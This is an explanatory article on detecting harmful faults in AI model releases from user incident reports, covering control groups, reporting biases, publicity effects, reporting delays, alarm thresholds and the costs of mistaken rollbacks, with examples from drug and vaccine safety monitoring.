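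Drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that appear only after approval. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises against calculating a side effect's frequency from voluntary reports. Because the rule gives an upper limit, it can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

The rule is also of little use for harms that occur anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a plan to follow 1,250 patients who received the painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, that would have meant a rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 cases were expected in such a group, so the plan included a concurrent control group of similar size. An AI service that normally receives 20 reports a day needs a comparison group for the same reason.

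### What can bias the comparison

The method assumes that use is split between the versions as intended. If an error sent 60% of use to the new version instead of 50%, an equally safe version would receive 60% of the reports and look 50% worse than the old one. Lindon and Malek recommend using the same sequential test to check the number of users in each group, to catch such an error early. The developer should also count only one report per user, because repeated complaints from the same person are not independent evidence.

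Users who notice the new version may report differently even if it is no more harmful. *Adverse events associated with unblinded, but not with blinded, statin therapy* (2017) measured an effect of this kind in a large trial of a cholesterol drug. While neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking the drug, the rate of muscle complaints was 2.03% a year with the drug and 2.00% with a placebo. After the trial, when everyone knew, the rate was 41% higher among patients taking the drug than among those not taking it. Some of that gap could have other causes, because patients were no longer assigned at random.

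In the example service, a bias of that size would be hard to distinguish from a real fault. If users were split equally between two equally safe versions, about 58.5% of reports would come from the new version, compared with the 60% that a real fault would produce. The developer can reduce the bias by not announcing which users have the new version, and by having reviewers judge reports without knowing which version they concern. Users may still recognise a change in style. Automated monitors that apply the same criteria to both groups are a useful check if the new style does not affect them too.

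Some faults affect both groups. Anthropic reported that a routine change to how it distributed requests between servers worsened one of its faults in August 2025. The share of requests to one model that were affected rose from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour. If a developer makes such a change for both versions at once, reports rise in both groups and the comparison doesn't reveal the fault. Anthropic also said it had no clear way to connect the complaints to each of its recent changes. A separate random comparison for each change would have let it do so.

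Comparing all users can also obscure a fault that affects only a few conversations. If a fault affects 0.8% of conversations, it has to multiply the harm rate in those conversations by more than 60 to raise the overall rate by half. One of the faults in Claude Code that Anthropic described in April 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Comparing only those sessions would have been more sensitive, but Anthropic would have had to know which sessions to compare. Anthropic has since promised more gradual releases and longer waiting periods for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence.

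A short comparison can also miss slow harms. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take weeks to develop, so a two-day canary cannot detect it, however many users it includes. The control group has to stay on the old version for at least as long as the harm takes to appear.

Harms to third parties are even harder to attribute to a version. Someone deceived by a scam message does not know which version wrote it, and the developer cannot assign the report to a group without tracing the conversation that produced the message. If the victim also uses the service, the report may be counted against the victim's version when the other one wrote the message. Misinformation from the new version can also lead users of the old one to complain, which moves the new version's share of reports back towards half and hides the difference.

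The developer must also measure the right outcome. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI reversed in April 2025 had done well in A/B tests, which are random comparisons of this kind.

### Keeping a permanent control group

When the new version reaches everyone, the control group disappears. The developer then has to rely on a predicted baseline again, just when rare and slow-developing harms are becoming visible. The developer can avoid this by keeping a small random group of users on the old version indefinitely.

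At the example service's size, a permanent group of 1% of users would send only one report every five days. Even a test that began on the day of a fault would need about 160 days to detect a 50% increase. A 5% group would shorten this to 33 days and a 10% group to 17 days. A CUSUM with a correct baseline takes about four days. If the service had ten times as much use, a 1% group would detect the increase in 16 days.

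A permanent group is therefore better for checking an alarm than for raising one. If a CUSUM signals after a week of bad press, the developer can check whether reports also rose among users of the old version. If reporting doubled, the weekly count in a group of 10% would rise from 14 to about 28, which would be strong evidence that the new version was not the only cause.

To keep some users on the old version, the developer would have to maintain two models and deny those users the improvements in the new one. If the new version is safer, they would also face more harm. Choosing different users each month would share the burden more fairly, but the comparison could then no longer reveal harms that take longer than a month to develop. However, a developer who keeps the old version running can roll back faster.

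A service as small as the example may only need to keep the old version ready and create a control group when an alarm occurs. The developer could immediately return a random half of users to the old version. This would halve the additional harm, and if the new version does produce 50% more reports, the comparison would confirm it in about six days. This approach is suitable only if the suspected harm is mild enough to leave the other half of users exposed while the developer waits.

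## When reporting changes but harm does not

Adjusting for exposure doesn't prevent false alarms when people become more likely to report harm. Suppose a news story about the example service doubles the reporting probability from 10% to 20%. Use and the harm rate stay the same, but reports rise from 20 a day to 40. The CUSUM then gains 40 × 0.405 − 10 = 6.2 points a day against a threshold of 6.9, so with one check each evening, the alarm usually comes on the first or second evening.

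A doubled harm rate would produce the same 40 reports a day as a doubled reporting rate, and no statistical method can distinguish the two from the daily count alone. If harms follow a Poisson distribution with mean h, and people report each one independently with probability q, then reports follow a Poisson distribution with mean h × q. Doubling h changes this mean exactly as doubling q does, so any series of counts is equally probable under either explanation, and the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however long the developer waits. The developer needs a second source of data to tell them apart.

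### Where harms are lost

Before a harm becomes a report, someone must notice it, connect it with the model, know where to report it and take the trouble to do so. The developer must then recognise the message as an incident report and assign it to the right version. The reporting probability is the product of the chances at each step. In the example, perhaps half of the people harmed notice, 80% of those blame the model, half of those know where to report, and half of those do so. If the developer loses none of the messages, the reporting probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%. A news story that raised the third figure to 80% and the fourth to 62.5% would double this probability to 20%, even though each figure rose by less than that.

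The stage at which reporting is most likely to fail depends on the harm. A user sees an insult at once but may never learn that a model's tax advice was wrong. A review of 21 studies found that many patients do not know that systems for reporting adverse drug reactions exist or how they work (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Patients lack knowledge on how to report adverse drug reactions*).

Drug safety researchers have measured under-reporting by searching intensively for side effects and then checking how many had reached the official system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) combined 37 such studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions had gone unreported. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening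 skin reaction, in which only 4% of 674 cases reached the national programme.

If a constant share of incidents goes unreported, the baseline already reflects it, but that share can change quickly. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020), in *The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, divided the rate of reports to VAERS, the main US vaccine reporting system, by the rate of the same condition in electronic health records. VAERS received reports of about 13% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after seasonal flu vaccines, and 76% after the 2009 H1N1 pandemic flu vaccine. Miller and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that health officials had promoted reporting during the pandemic. If both vaccines had carried the same risk of anaphylaxis, the pandemic vaccine would have produced nearly six times as many reports of it per dose.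 The comparison is approximate because the studies behind it did not all confirm cases in the same way.

### Publicity and changes in the rules

Publicity can change the number of reports, as in a well-documented case from New Zealand. In 2017 the country's medicines agency moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Some patients complained to journalists that the new version was less effective and caused side effects. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports sent to the national monitoring centre. The average rose from 6 a month before any coverage to about 25 during a period of newspaper stories, fell back, and then reached 79 during four months of television coverage.

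Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month, and reports of dizziness, which the items did not mention, rose from 0.2 to 7. Both times, reports returned to about their original level after the coverage ended, although patients were still taking the drug. A lasting fault in the drug would not normally produce that pattern, but a developer who has to decide within days cannot wait to see whether reports fall.

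MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase largely to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice more symptoms or feel worse. The coverage may therefore have changed what patients experienced as well as their willingness to report it. Similarly, chatbot users who have read that a model has become hostile could start to interpret ordinary replies as hostile.

A rule change can affect reporting as much as a news story. Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, used 407,882 reports to calculate yearly reporting rates among patients with prescriptions. The rate more than doubled, from 5.6 reports per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018, probably because drug companies had to forward all reports of non-serious reactions to the European database from November 2017. An AI developer could cause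 a similar jump by moving its feedback button or starting to count complaints from a business customer's help desk.

Reporting can also change gradually. In *Does additional monitoring status increase the reporting of adverse drug reactions?*, Segec, Slattery and colleagues (2020) found no immediate jump in reports after European regulators placed 11 medicines under "additional monitoring", but they did find a significant gradual rise. A slow rise can cause a false alarm in a CUSUM. In the example, an increase in the reporting probability from 10% to 11% would be enough to cause one within a year, on average.

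### Campaigns and fatigue

An organised campaign can push a chart past its threshold within an hour. If 200 people agreed to complain about the example service on the same day, they would add 200 × 0.405 = 81 points to a score with a threshold of 6.9. The developer should not simply discard these complaints, because people also organise when something is wrong. It can ask for the conversation behind each complaint and have reviewers check a random sample. But even if every complaint were genuine, the campaign would not show that harm had increased, because the service causes about 200 harms on an ordinary day, of which people normally report 20. Conversation dates spread evenly over the past six months suggest that people are reporting old problems, while dates concentrated after a recent update suggest a fault.

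Reporting can also decline. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a children's hospital that ran a programme to encourage staff to report drug reactions. Reports rose dramatically, then returned to their earlier level within a year. If users of the example service grew tired of reporting and the probability of reporting a harm fell from 10% to 7%, a sound model would produce 14 reports a day. A fault that raised the harm rate by half would bring the count to 21, close to the usual 20, and the CUSUM would probably miss it.

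New products tend to attract more reports than established ones, a pattern known in drug safety as the Weber effect. A developer who compares the first weeks of a new model with the last weeks of the old one may therefore judge the new model too harshly. Comparing the first weeks of both models would be fairer if the two launches received similar attention. However, novelty often overlaps with other influences on reporting. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* concludes that it is impossible to separate the effects of novelty, media attention and legal changes on report numbers.

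### Late reports

People often report a harm days after it happened, so a chart of reports by date of harm makes the most recent days look too safe. Nowcasting corrects for this by estimating how many reports are still to come. The developer first measures the usual delays. Suppose half of all reports arrive on the day of the harm, 75% by the next day, 90% within two days and all within three. The table shows what the developer sees on Friday evening if a fault began on Wednesday.

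| Day of harm | Reports received so far | Share usually received by now | Estimated final count | Expected so far from a sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 19 | 100% | 19 | 20 |
| Wednesday (fault starts) | 27 | 90% | 30 | 18 |
| Thursday | 24 | 75% | 32 | 15 |
| Friday | 14 | 50% | 28 | 10 |

The raw counts fall after Wednesday, but the estimated final counts stay near 30. The developer should not put these estimates directly into the CUSUM, however. Friday's 14 reports would count as 28, which would double any chance error in them. It is better to keep the actual reports and reduce the expected count, so that each day changes the score by

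reports so far × ln(r) − (r − 1) × μ × share received

The score starts at zero on Tuesday and is 4.9 on Friday evening. Using the estimated counts would have given 6.5, and ignoring the delays would have given zero. The developer recalculates the score every evening as late reports arrive.

The alternative is to chart reports by the day they arrive. This requires no estimate, but the fault appears gradually, with 5 additional reports on the first day, 7.5 on the second and 9 on the third. Ignoring overshoot, this chart takes about 4.8 days to raise an alarm, compared with 4.0 for the nowcast and 3.2 for a chart with no reporting delays. Nowcasting therefore recovers about half of the time lost to reporting delays.

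Publicity can also make the nowcast wrong by changing how quickly people report. If a news story led users to file 75% of reports on the day of the harm instead of 50%, a sound model with 20 eventual reports for that day would have 15 by the first evening. The nowcast, still based on 50%, would double these to 30, the increase that the developer fears.

### A test of all three corrections on public data

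In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct public records of AI incidents for delay, exposure and media attention together. They wanted to place each type of incident in one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", much as health agencies describe the stage of an epidemic. They used data from the AI Incident Database on self-driving cars and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video).

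To correct for reporting delay, the team fitted a distribution to the time between each incident and its report, then used it to raise the counts for recent months. The 75 self-driving incidents from 2014 to 2025 had a mean delay of 170 days, but the fitted curve has a median of only about 17 days, so a minority of very late reports accounts for much of the mean. Deepfake reports since 2021 were faster, with a median delay of one day and a mean of 17. The team still allowed the correction to multiply the latest month's deepfake count by up to five, so two additional reports could add ten to the corrected count.

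To measure exposure, the researchers used the miles that companies reported driving autonomously in California. Deepfakes have no comparable measure, so they used the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on GitHub. To account for media attention, they included Google searches for "deepfake" in a regression that predicted the number of incidents. They made no such correction for cars because they judged that bursts of coverage after crashes were too short to bias the series.

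The media correction was imprecise. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches was associated with 88% more deepfake incidents, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A more basic weakness is that searches can rise because harm has risen, in which case the correction would remove part of the real increase. Similarly, a developer who adjusted for press coverage could hide the fault that caused the coverage.

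Self-driving cars allowed a rare check on the results, because companies testing them in California must report every collision within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these mandatory reports with the public database month by month and found a correlation of 0.12. Shifting the series by two months, to allow for slow press coverage, raised it to 0.20, which was still not significant. When the team assigned a phase to each month from each source, the phases matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

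The clearest failure involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions then fell from 6–8 a month to nearly zero. But in the public database, standardised risk was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the team attributes to press coverage. Although the difference was not statistically significant, a rule based on that database would have missed the improvement.

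Some of the disagreement has other causes. The public database included incidents outside California and cars with a human supervisor, and it recorded an average of only about 0.6 self-driving incidents a month. Counts that small vary so much by chance that the correlation could be weak even with a perfect link to the true risk.

Abraham and colleagues concluded that their models, and similar ones, were inadequate for judging risk without human experts. To show what experts could add, they read the incident reports themselves, excluded the supervised cars and identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, an incident in 2022 that marked Cruise's arrival, and Cruise's exit in 2023. This is weak evidence that a panel would do better, because the researchers already knew the industry's history and did not test an independent panel. They also acknowledge that the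 turning points mark changes in the number of cars on the road rather than in the danger of each car. A developer has much better data on exposure and dates, but faces the same uncertainty about media attention.

### Duplicates and clusters

News coverage also leads many people to report the same event. The 75 self-driving incidents generated 565 press reports. In an analysis based on report dates, Abraham and colleagues found that the variance of the monthly counts was at least 12 times the mean. When they counted each self-driving incident once, in the month it occurred, the variance was 1.2 times the mean, close to the Poisson value of 1.

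A few clusters are enough to cause trouble. If separate cases follow a Poisson distribution and each case leads to K reports, then

variance of reports ÷ mean of reports = average of K² ÷ average of K

Suppose the example service has 16 separate cases a day. Most lead to one report, but one in 36 spreads online and leads to ten. The average is still 20 reports a day, but the variance is 60, three times the mean. A cluster of ten reports every two or three days is therefore enough to cause a false alarm every month or two.

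One remedy is to base the chart on the negative binomial distribution. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle, 2014) describes software for detecting disease outbreaks that includes a CUSUM of this kind. Such a chart gives fewer false alarms but detects real increases more slowly. With the variance in the example, the estimated delay for a 50% increase rises from 3.2 days to about 10.5. If the developer can instead merge the duplicates and count the 16 separate cases, the delay is about four days. Reports that share a conversation, a screenshot or an unusual prompt are good candidates for merging. But the developer should not merge separate harms that merely look alike, because a real fault often produces many similar cases.

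Past bursts of reports can also hide later faults by raising the alarm threshold. Salmon and colleagues describe a simple method that sets each week's threshold from the mean and spread of the previous seven weeks' counts. After a 2011 outbreak of salmonella from sprouts in Germany, the threshold rose so high that the method would have missed a smaller outbreak. A developer should therefore remove known publicity-driven bursts from the data it uses to set the baseline.

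### Reports that change after an alarm

Reviewers sometimes find that a report described no harm, concerned another company's model or belonged to a different version. By then, the original count may already have triggered an alarm. In the vaccine example that Silva and Maro use, an alarm at the first look at the data requires all four adverse events to fall in the four weeks after vaccination. If reviewers later move one of the four to the comparison period, the corrected result is one that chance produces 11.1% of the time, although the plan allowed only 2.5% at that look.

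Investigators usually freeze the data as they were at each look, or restart the test as if they had used none of the permitted false-alarm probability. Silva and Maro consider both practices unsatisfactory. In their alternative, robust alpha spending, the analyst decides in advance how many wrongly counted events to tolerate. The method then sets thresholds that keep the false-alarm probability within the planned limit even if there are that many errors. In simple cases, this raises each threshold by the number tolerated. The method also extends the maximum period of surveillance to keep the chance of detecting a real increase high.

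The table gives the results for Poisson counts from simulations that tested the method with a 5% limit on false alarms. The last column assumes that the rate has doubled and that the tolerated errors never occur, so it shows how much performance the method loses by allowing for those errors unnecessarily.

| Wrongly counted events | False alarms with no tolerance | False alarms when the tolerance matches the errors | Average events before detection with that tolerance |
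|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 16.1 |
| 1 | 8.5% | 4.7% | 18.5 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 5.2% | 21.0 |
| 3 | 17.0% | 4.7% | 23.4 |

Each tolerated error requires about two and a half additional events, or eight or nine when the test compares an exposed group with a control group of equal size. Silva and Maro also applied the method to real data on a known side effect. At the first look, 16 of 20 events were in the treated group, exactly enough for an alarm. When they extracted the data again months later, one event in the comparison group had disappeared. With a tolerance of one error, the threshold would have been 17, and the correct alarm could not have come until a later look.

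A fixed tolerance suits rare, severe harms better than the example service's ordinary reports. If reviewers eventually rejected 10% of reports, 20 of the 200 received in ten days would be wrong, too many for a small tolerance to cover. The baseline can account for this steady error if the developer counts old and new reports at the same stage of review. If the baseline included only the 18 reports a day that passed review, while the current count included all 20, a sound model would look 11% worse.

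### Finding out whether harm has changed

A comparison stream is a second series of reports that publicity affects but the suspected fault does not. Suppose the example service also receives 40 reports a day about harms that the fault could not cause. The suspected harm then accounts for 20 of 60 reports, or one-third. If a news story doubles all reporting, the counts become 40 and 80 and the share stays at one-third. If the harm rate doubles instead, the counts become 40 and 40 and the share rises to one-half. A sequential test of the share would detect the doubled harm rate within about a day, while the news story alone would lower the test's score.

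The comparison works only if publicity affects both streams equally. In New Zealand, reports of the three side effects that MacKrill and colleagues chose as controls rose from a total of 0.8 a month to 16, a factor of 20, while reports of suicidal thoughts rose by a factor of 60. Adjusting for the controls would therefore have removed most of the increase but left a threefold rise that looked like a real harm. These ratios are rough because the starting numbers were very small. Reports of the same harm from users who remain on the old version are a better comparison, provided that users don't know which version they have.

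Random audits can help distinguish a change in reporting from a change in harm because they don't depend on anyone reporting. Reviewers count the harms in a random sample of conversations. If reports have doubled but the audited harm rate hasn't changed, people have probably become more willing to report. However, when harms are rare, the sample has to be large. At 20 harms per million conversations, reviewers would have to read about 390,000 conversations to detect a doubling of the harm rate at the 5% significance level.

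An automated filter can make audits practical. Suppose a filter flags one conversation in 1,000 and catches half of all harms. Then 100 of the 10,000 conversations flagged each day, or 1%, would be harmful. Reviewers would need a random sample of only about 770 flagged conversations to detect a doubling to 2%. This works only if the filter keeps catching the same share of harms, and it may miss a new kind of fault. Audits also miss harms that don't appear in the conversation, such as the consequences of following bad advice.

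The last option is to give more weight to reports of severe harms, which publicity may affect less. The German data support this: Dubrall and colleagues found that the rate for serious reactions stayed between 2.9 and 3.4 per 10,000 patients from 2012 to 2020, even though the total reporting rate more than doubled between 2017 and 2018, mainly because consumers reported more non-serious reactions. The weighting helps less when the publicity is about the severe harm itself. In New Zealand, reports of suicidal thoughts rose more than reports of any of the milder control symptoms, and people reported a far higher share of anaphylaxis cases for the pandemic vaccine.

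Severity grades also depend on judgement. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two people coded publicly reported AI incidents involving children. Their agreement on whether to flag an incident for its plausible worst case was only moderate (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A chart of severe reports is also slow to detect changes. If one report in 20 described a severe harm, the example service would receive one such report a day, and a CUSUM would take about 18 days to detect a doubling and 64 days to detect a 50% increase.

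## Setting the threshold: late rollbacks against mistaken ones

Raising a chart's threshold by one point divides the number of false alarms by about e, or 2.7. In the example service, it also delays detection of a 50% increase by 1/2.16 ≈ 0.46 days, during which about 46 more harms occur. The best threshold therefore depends on how bad a false rollback is compared with leaving a fault in place.

### A simple cost model

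Suppose that a fault begins about once every 100 days and that the developer rolls back the model at every alarm. A convenient unit of cost is one day of an undetected fault, which in the example means 100 additional harms. A false rollback costs as much as five such days. If the threshold is h, a sound model triggers a false alarm about once every e^h days, and each fault lasts about h/2.16 days before the alarm. The average cost per day is then

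cost = 5e^(−h) + h / (2.16 × 100)

Raising h reduces the first term and increases the second. The total is lowest where a small change in h alters both terms equally, which happens at

h = ln(5 × 2.16 × 100) = ln(1,080) ≈ 7.0

The delay is then about 3.2 days, and a false alarm occurs about once every three years. The three numbers in the logarithm are the cost of a false rollback, the information per day and the average number of days between faults. In the table, only one input changes at a time.

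| Change to the example | Threshold | Delay | Average time to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 3.2 days | 3 years |
| A false rollback costs 50 days of the fault | 9.3 | 4.3 days | 30 years |
| A false rollback costs half a day of the fault | 4.7 | 2.2 days | 108 days |
| Faults begin once in 1,000 days | 9.3 | 4.3 days | 30 years |
| Faults begin once in 20 days | 5.4 | 2.5 days | 216 days |
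| The fault raises reports by 25% | 6.4 | 11 days | 580 days |

The last row keeps the cost of a false rollback at 500 harms, which equals ten days of the smaller fault.

Rough inputs are good enough, because a tenfold error in the cost of a false rollback moves the threshold by only 2.3 points. A threshold one point too high raises the total cost by about 5%, and one point too low raises it by 9%. An error of three points raises the cost by about a quarter if the threshold is too high but triples it if the threshold is too low, so a developer who is unsure should choose the higher threshold.

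The formula does not account for overshoot, so false alarms are rarer and the delay is longer than it predicts. With daily checks, allowing for overshoot lowers the best threshold to about 5.4, which again produces a false alarm about every three years and a delay of about 3.3 days. The formula also assumes that the developer knows the baseline and the size of the fault, and that reports do not cluster.

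Finally, it assumes that every day of a fault does the same harm, which is wrong if the harm spreads. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes Vincent Poor's solution for harm that multiplies by a factor β with each further day. The developer adds ln(β) to the CUSUM score every day. If the harm doubles daily, the example score rises on days with at least 23 reports instead of 25, but the threshold must also rise to keep the same average run length.

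### Shiryaev's formulation

In the 1960s the mathematician Albert Shiryaev solved a more formal version of the problem. A fault has the same small chance ρ of starting each day, and the developer wants to minimise the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the expected delay. The best rule is to raise the alarm when the probability that a fault has begun, given all the reports so far, reaches a fixed level. Each day the developer first allows for the chance that a fault began that day, and then applies Bayes' rule:

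q = p + (1 − p)ρ

new p = qL / (qL + 1 − q)

Here p is the previous day's probability and L is the day's likelihood ratio. With ρ = 1%, the five daily counts in the CUSUM example (18, 22, 31, 28 and 33) give probabilities of 0.1%, 0.4%, 15%, 43% and 96%.

*Asymptotic Optimality of Mixture Rules for Detecting Changes in General Stochastic Models* (2018) derives the level at which to act. If the alarm comes when the odds of a fault reach A, the probability of a false alarm is about 1/A, and the delay grows by ln(A) divided by the information per day. Balancing the two gives

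A = information per day / cost of one day's delay

where the cost of delay is a fraction of the cost of a false rollback. In the example this is 2.16/0.2 = 10.8, or a probability of 92%, so the alarm comes on the fifth day. Dividing the odds of 10.8 by the daily 1% chance of a fault gives 1,080, the same number as in the simple model. The agreement is not a coincidence, because Shiryaev's odds divided by ρ approach the Shiryaev–Roberts total as faults become rare.

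These approximations work best when false alarms are rare. *Multisource Bayesian sequential change detection* (2007) calculated the exact optimum for Poisson data at 18 penalties for delay, and the approximation agreed well when the penalty was small. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, compared formulas that allow for overshoot with simulations. At a threshold where 12% of simulated alarms were false, the formulas predicted 14%, and they predicted a delay of 10.3 observations when the simulated delay was 6.9. At a much higher threshold, they predicted the false-alarm probability almost exactly but still overestimated the delay, at 21.1 observations compared with 18.6 in simulation. The delay formula applies to a fault that starts at the first observation, when the score is furthest from the threshold.

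A developer may also not know how large the increase will be. *Adaptive Poisson disorder problem* extends Shiryaev's rule to this case by giving the raised rate a probability distribution.

Shiryaev's problem ends at the first alarm, but a developer who finds that an alarm was false will resume monitoring. For that situation, *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) considers a chart that restarts from zero after every false alarm. If the fault lies far in the future, the Shiryaev–Roberts chart has the shortest average delay of any rule with the same time between false alarms. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) recommends this approach for detecting attacks on computer networks. But *Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Generalized Shiryaev--Roberts Detection Procedure* (2013) says it suits cases where a false alarm does much less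 harm than detecting the change one observation late. An alarm that only starts a review can meet that condition, but a false rollback that does as much harm as five days of a fault does not.

### How often an alarm is right

Faults can also be present from the first day of a release. *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) allows for this by giving the first day its own probability of a fault. If one release in 20 is faulty from the start, the developer in the example would start with p = 5% instead of zero. Such a fault would then take about 2.4 days to detect instead of 3.2.

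The share of faulty releases also determines how far a developer can trust an alarm. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 releases, of which 50 are faulty, with a test that detects 90% of faulty releases and has a 5% chance of flagging a sound one. The test flags 45 faulty releases and about 48 sound ones, so only about half of its alarms are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 releases were faulty, about 15% of alarms would be right. In the first case, lowering the chance of a false alarm to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms from about half to 83%, provided that the test still detected 90% of faulty releases.

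Microsoft has achieved much better figures for ordinary software. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that monitors updates to Microsoft's Azure cloud service and stops those that seem to cause faults. In one part of the service, it monitored more than 1,200 regional deployments, raised two false alarms and missed two faults. A summary of the work, *Gandalf* (2020), reports 39 alarms in total, so 95% of them were correct. If each alarm concerned a different deployment, only about 3% of deployments were faulty, and a sound one had less than a 0.2% chance of triggering an alarm. If that chance had been 5%, there would have been about 58 false alarms, and most alarms would have been wrong.

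Gandalf had much better data than a developer who relies on user reports. It used crashes, failed requests and other machine signals, which are plentiful and arrive within minutes. Even so, it had to identify which of more than 300 deployments a day had caused a fault. Li and colleagues warn that false alarms delay good updates, waste engineers' time and eventually make engineers distrust the system.

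### Reviewing an alarm before acting

A review gives staff time to check whether exposure, publicity or duplicate reports explain an alarm, but it leaves any real fault in place while they work. Suppose a review takes half a day, uses staff time equivalent to a tenth of a day of the fault, and clears nine out of ten false alarms. A false alarm then does as much harm, on average, as 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.6 days of the fault instead of five, so the best threshold falls from 7.0 to 4.9.

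The chart now raises the alarm at 2.3 days and the rollback happens at 2.8 days, compared with 3.2 days without a review. False alarms become more common, at one every 130 days, but a false rollback occurs only about once in three and a half years. The lower threshold brings the alarm forward by about a day, so a review that takes much longer than that would make the rollback later than it would be without a review. If reviewers wrongly dismissed one real fault in ten, the developer would lose most of the benefit.

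A half-day review may be difficult to achieve. Chen and colleagues found that generative AI incidents at Microsoft took 1.12 time units to mitigate on average, compared with 0.65 for other services (they do not disclose the unit). One reason was that people had reported many of the incidents, and staff often had to reassign them to another team. False alarms were also nearly three times as common as in other services. The researchers note that on-call engineers, who work to tight deadlines, favour quick fixes such as rollbacks.

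O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing for such reviews with a dedicated response team, typically on duty around the clock, and agreeing in advance who can decide on a restriction. They also list reasons a company might hesitate, including lost revenue, legal risk, damage to its reputation and the chance that less careful competitors will gain. In the cost model, a developer who exaggerated the cost of a false rollback tenfold would delay the alarm by only about a day, but the same motives could prevent a rollback altogether during a review. The developer should therefore write down before release what evidence would justify dismissing an alarm.

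### What a mistaken rollback costs

The older model also causes harm, and a newer one may be safer in ways the chart does not measure. Suppose the example service's old version causes 220 harms a day and a sound new version causes 200. A mistaken rollback lasting 25 days would cause 500 extra harms, the same number the fault adds in five days. A correct rollback would also help less, preventing 80 harms a day instead of 100.

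A rollback does not always restore a system that the developer has tested. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration that produced it, and that changing a prompt, tool or workflow can invalidate earlier tests. If the developer has changed the surrounding tools since the old model was in service, a rollback may combine that model with tools it was never tested with.

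A rollback can also remove security fixes. Li and colleagues mention an urgent Azure update in 2018 that protected customers from Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in computer processors. A false alarm that stopped it would have left customers exposed. Similarly, an older AI model may lack training against a known method of bypassing its safeguards. Rolling back would also disrupt businesses that built products on the new model, and some users may object strongly, as they did when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

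The main argument for acting early is that a developer can reverse a rollback but not a death. If each harm were given ten times the weight and a false rollback the same weight as before, a false rollback would be as bad as half a day of the fault instead of five days. The developer would then act after 2.2 days instead of 3.2, which would prevent about 100 harms per fault, but false rollbacks would become ten times as frequent, at about one every 108 days.

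This argument depends on two premises, either of which can be false. The first is that the harm from a mistaken rollback is reversible. Restoring the new model does not undo injuries that the older one caused, or a theft that a missing security fix allowed. Critics of the withdrawal of the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield made a similar point about the children who went without it. If the 500 harms from a mistaken rollback were as serious and permanent as those from the fault, both losses would rise tenfold and the threshold would stay at 7.0.

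The second premise is that acting early prevents the irreversible harm. This is plausible when the earlier version is known to be safer, or when the developer can switch off the dangerous feature. It is less plausible when both versions have the same fault, or when users would turn to a more dangerous product. The argument is strongest for a temporary restriction that has few downsides and prevents most of the harm.

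### When one case is enough

For a harm that should almost never happen, the developer cannot wait for a trend. Suppose a sound model leads to one confirmed case every 1,000 days, a faulty model leads to one every ten days, and such faults begin once every 1,000 days. Shiryaev's method then gives a fault probability of about 1% before any case has occurred and 49% after the first.

Whether a 49% chance that the model is faulty justifies a rollback depends on how severe the harm is. If one case is as bad as 10,000 ordinary harms, a faulty model does the equivalent of 1,000 ordinary harms a day on average. A mistaken rollback does the equivalent of 500. At roughly even odds, the expected harm is about 500 from waiting one more day and about 250 from rolling back, so the developer should roll back at once.

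This reasoning depends on the report being confirmed. If people mistakenly report the same harm once every 20 days, an unconfirmed report is only about three times as probable with a faulty model as with a sound one, so it would raise the probability of a fault from 1% to about 3%. The developer can restrict the relevant feature while staff check the report, since the restriction would be brief if the report proved wrong. A developer who has never estimated the normal rate of such reports will not know how strongly an unconfirmed one suggests a fault.

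### Watching hundreds of streams

A developer may want separate charts for each type of harm, product and language. If each of 100 charts raises a false alarm every 1,080 days on average, the developer would get a false alarm about every 11 days. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2026) studies how to decide which data streams have changed while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged streams that have not changed.

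Dandapanthula and Ramdas first showed that no rule with a finite average run length can limit the false discovery rate at every time the developer might stop. Even if every stream is sound, the rule will eventually flag one, and a developer who stops then has a list made up entirely of false discoveries. The researchers therefore let the permitted error grow with the expected length of monitoring. A developer who plans to stop within a set period can still keep the false discovery rate below a chosen level.

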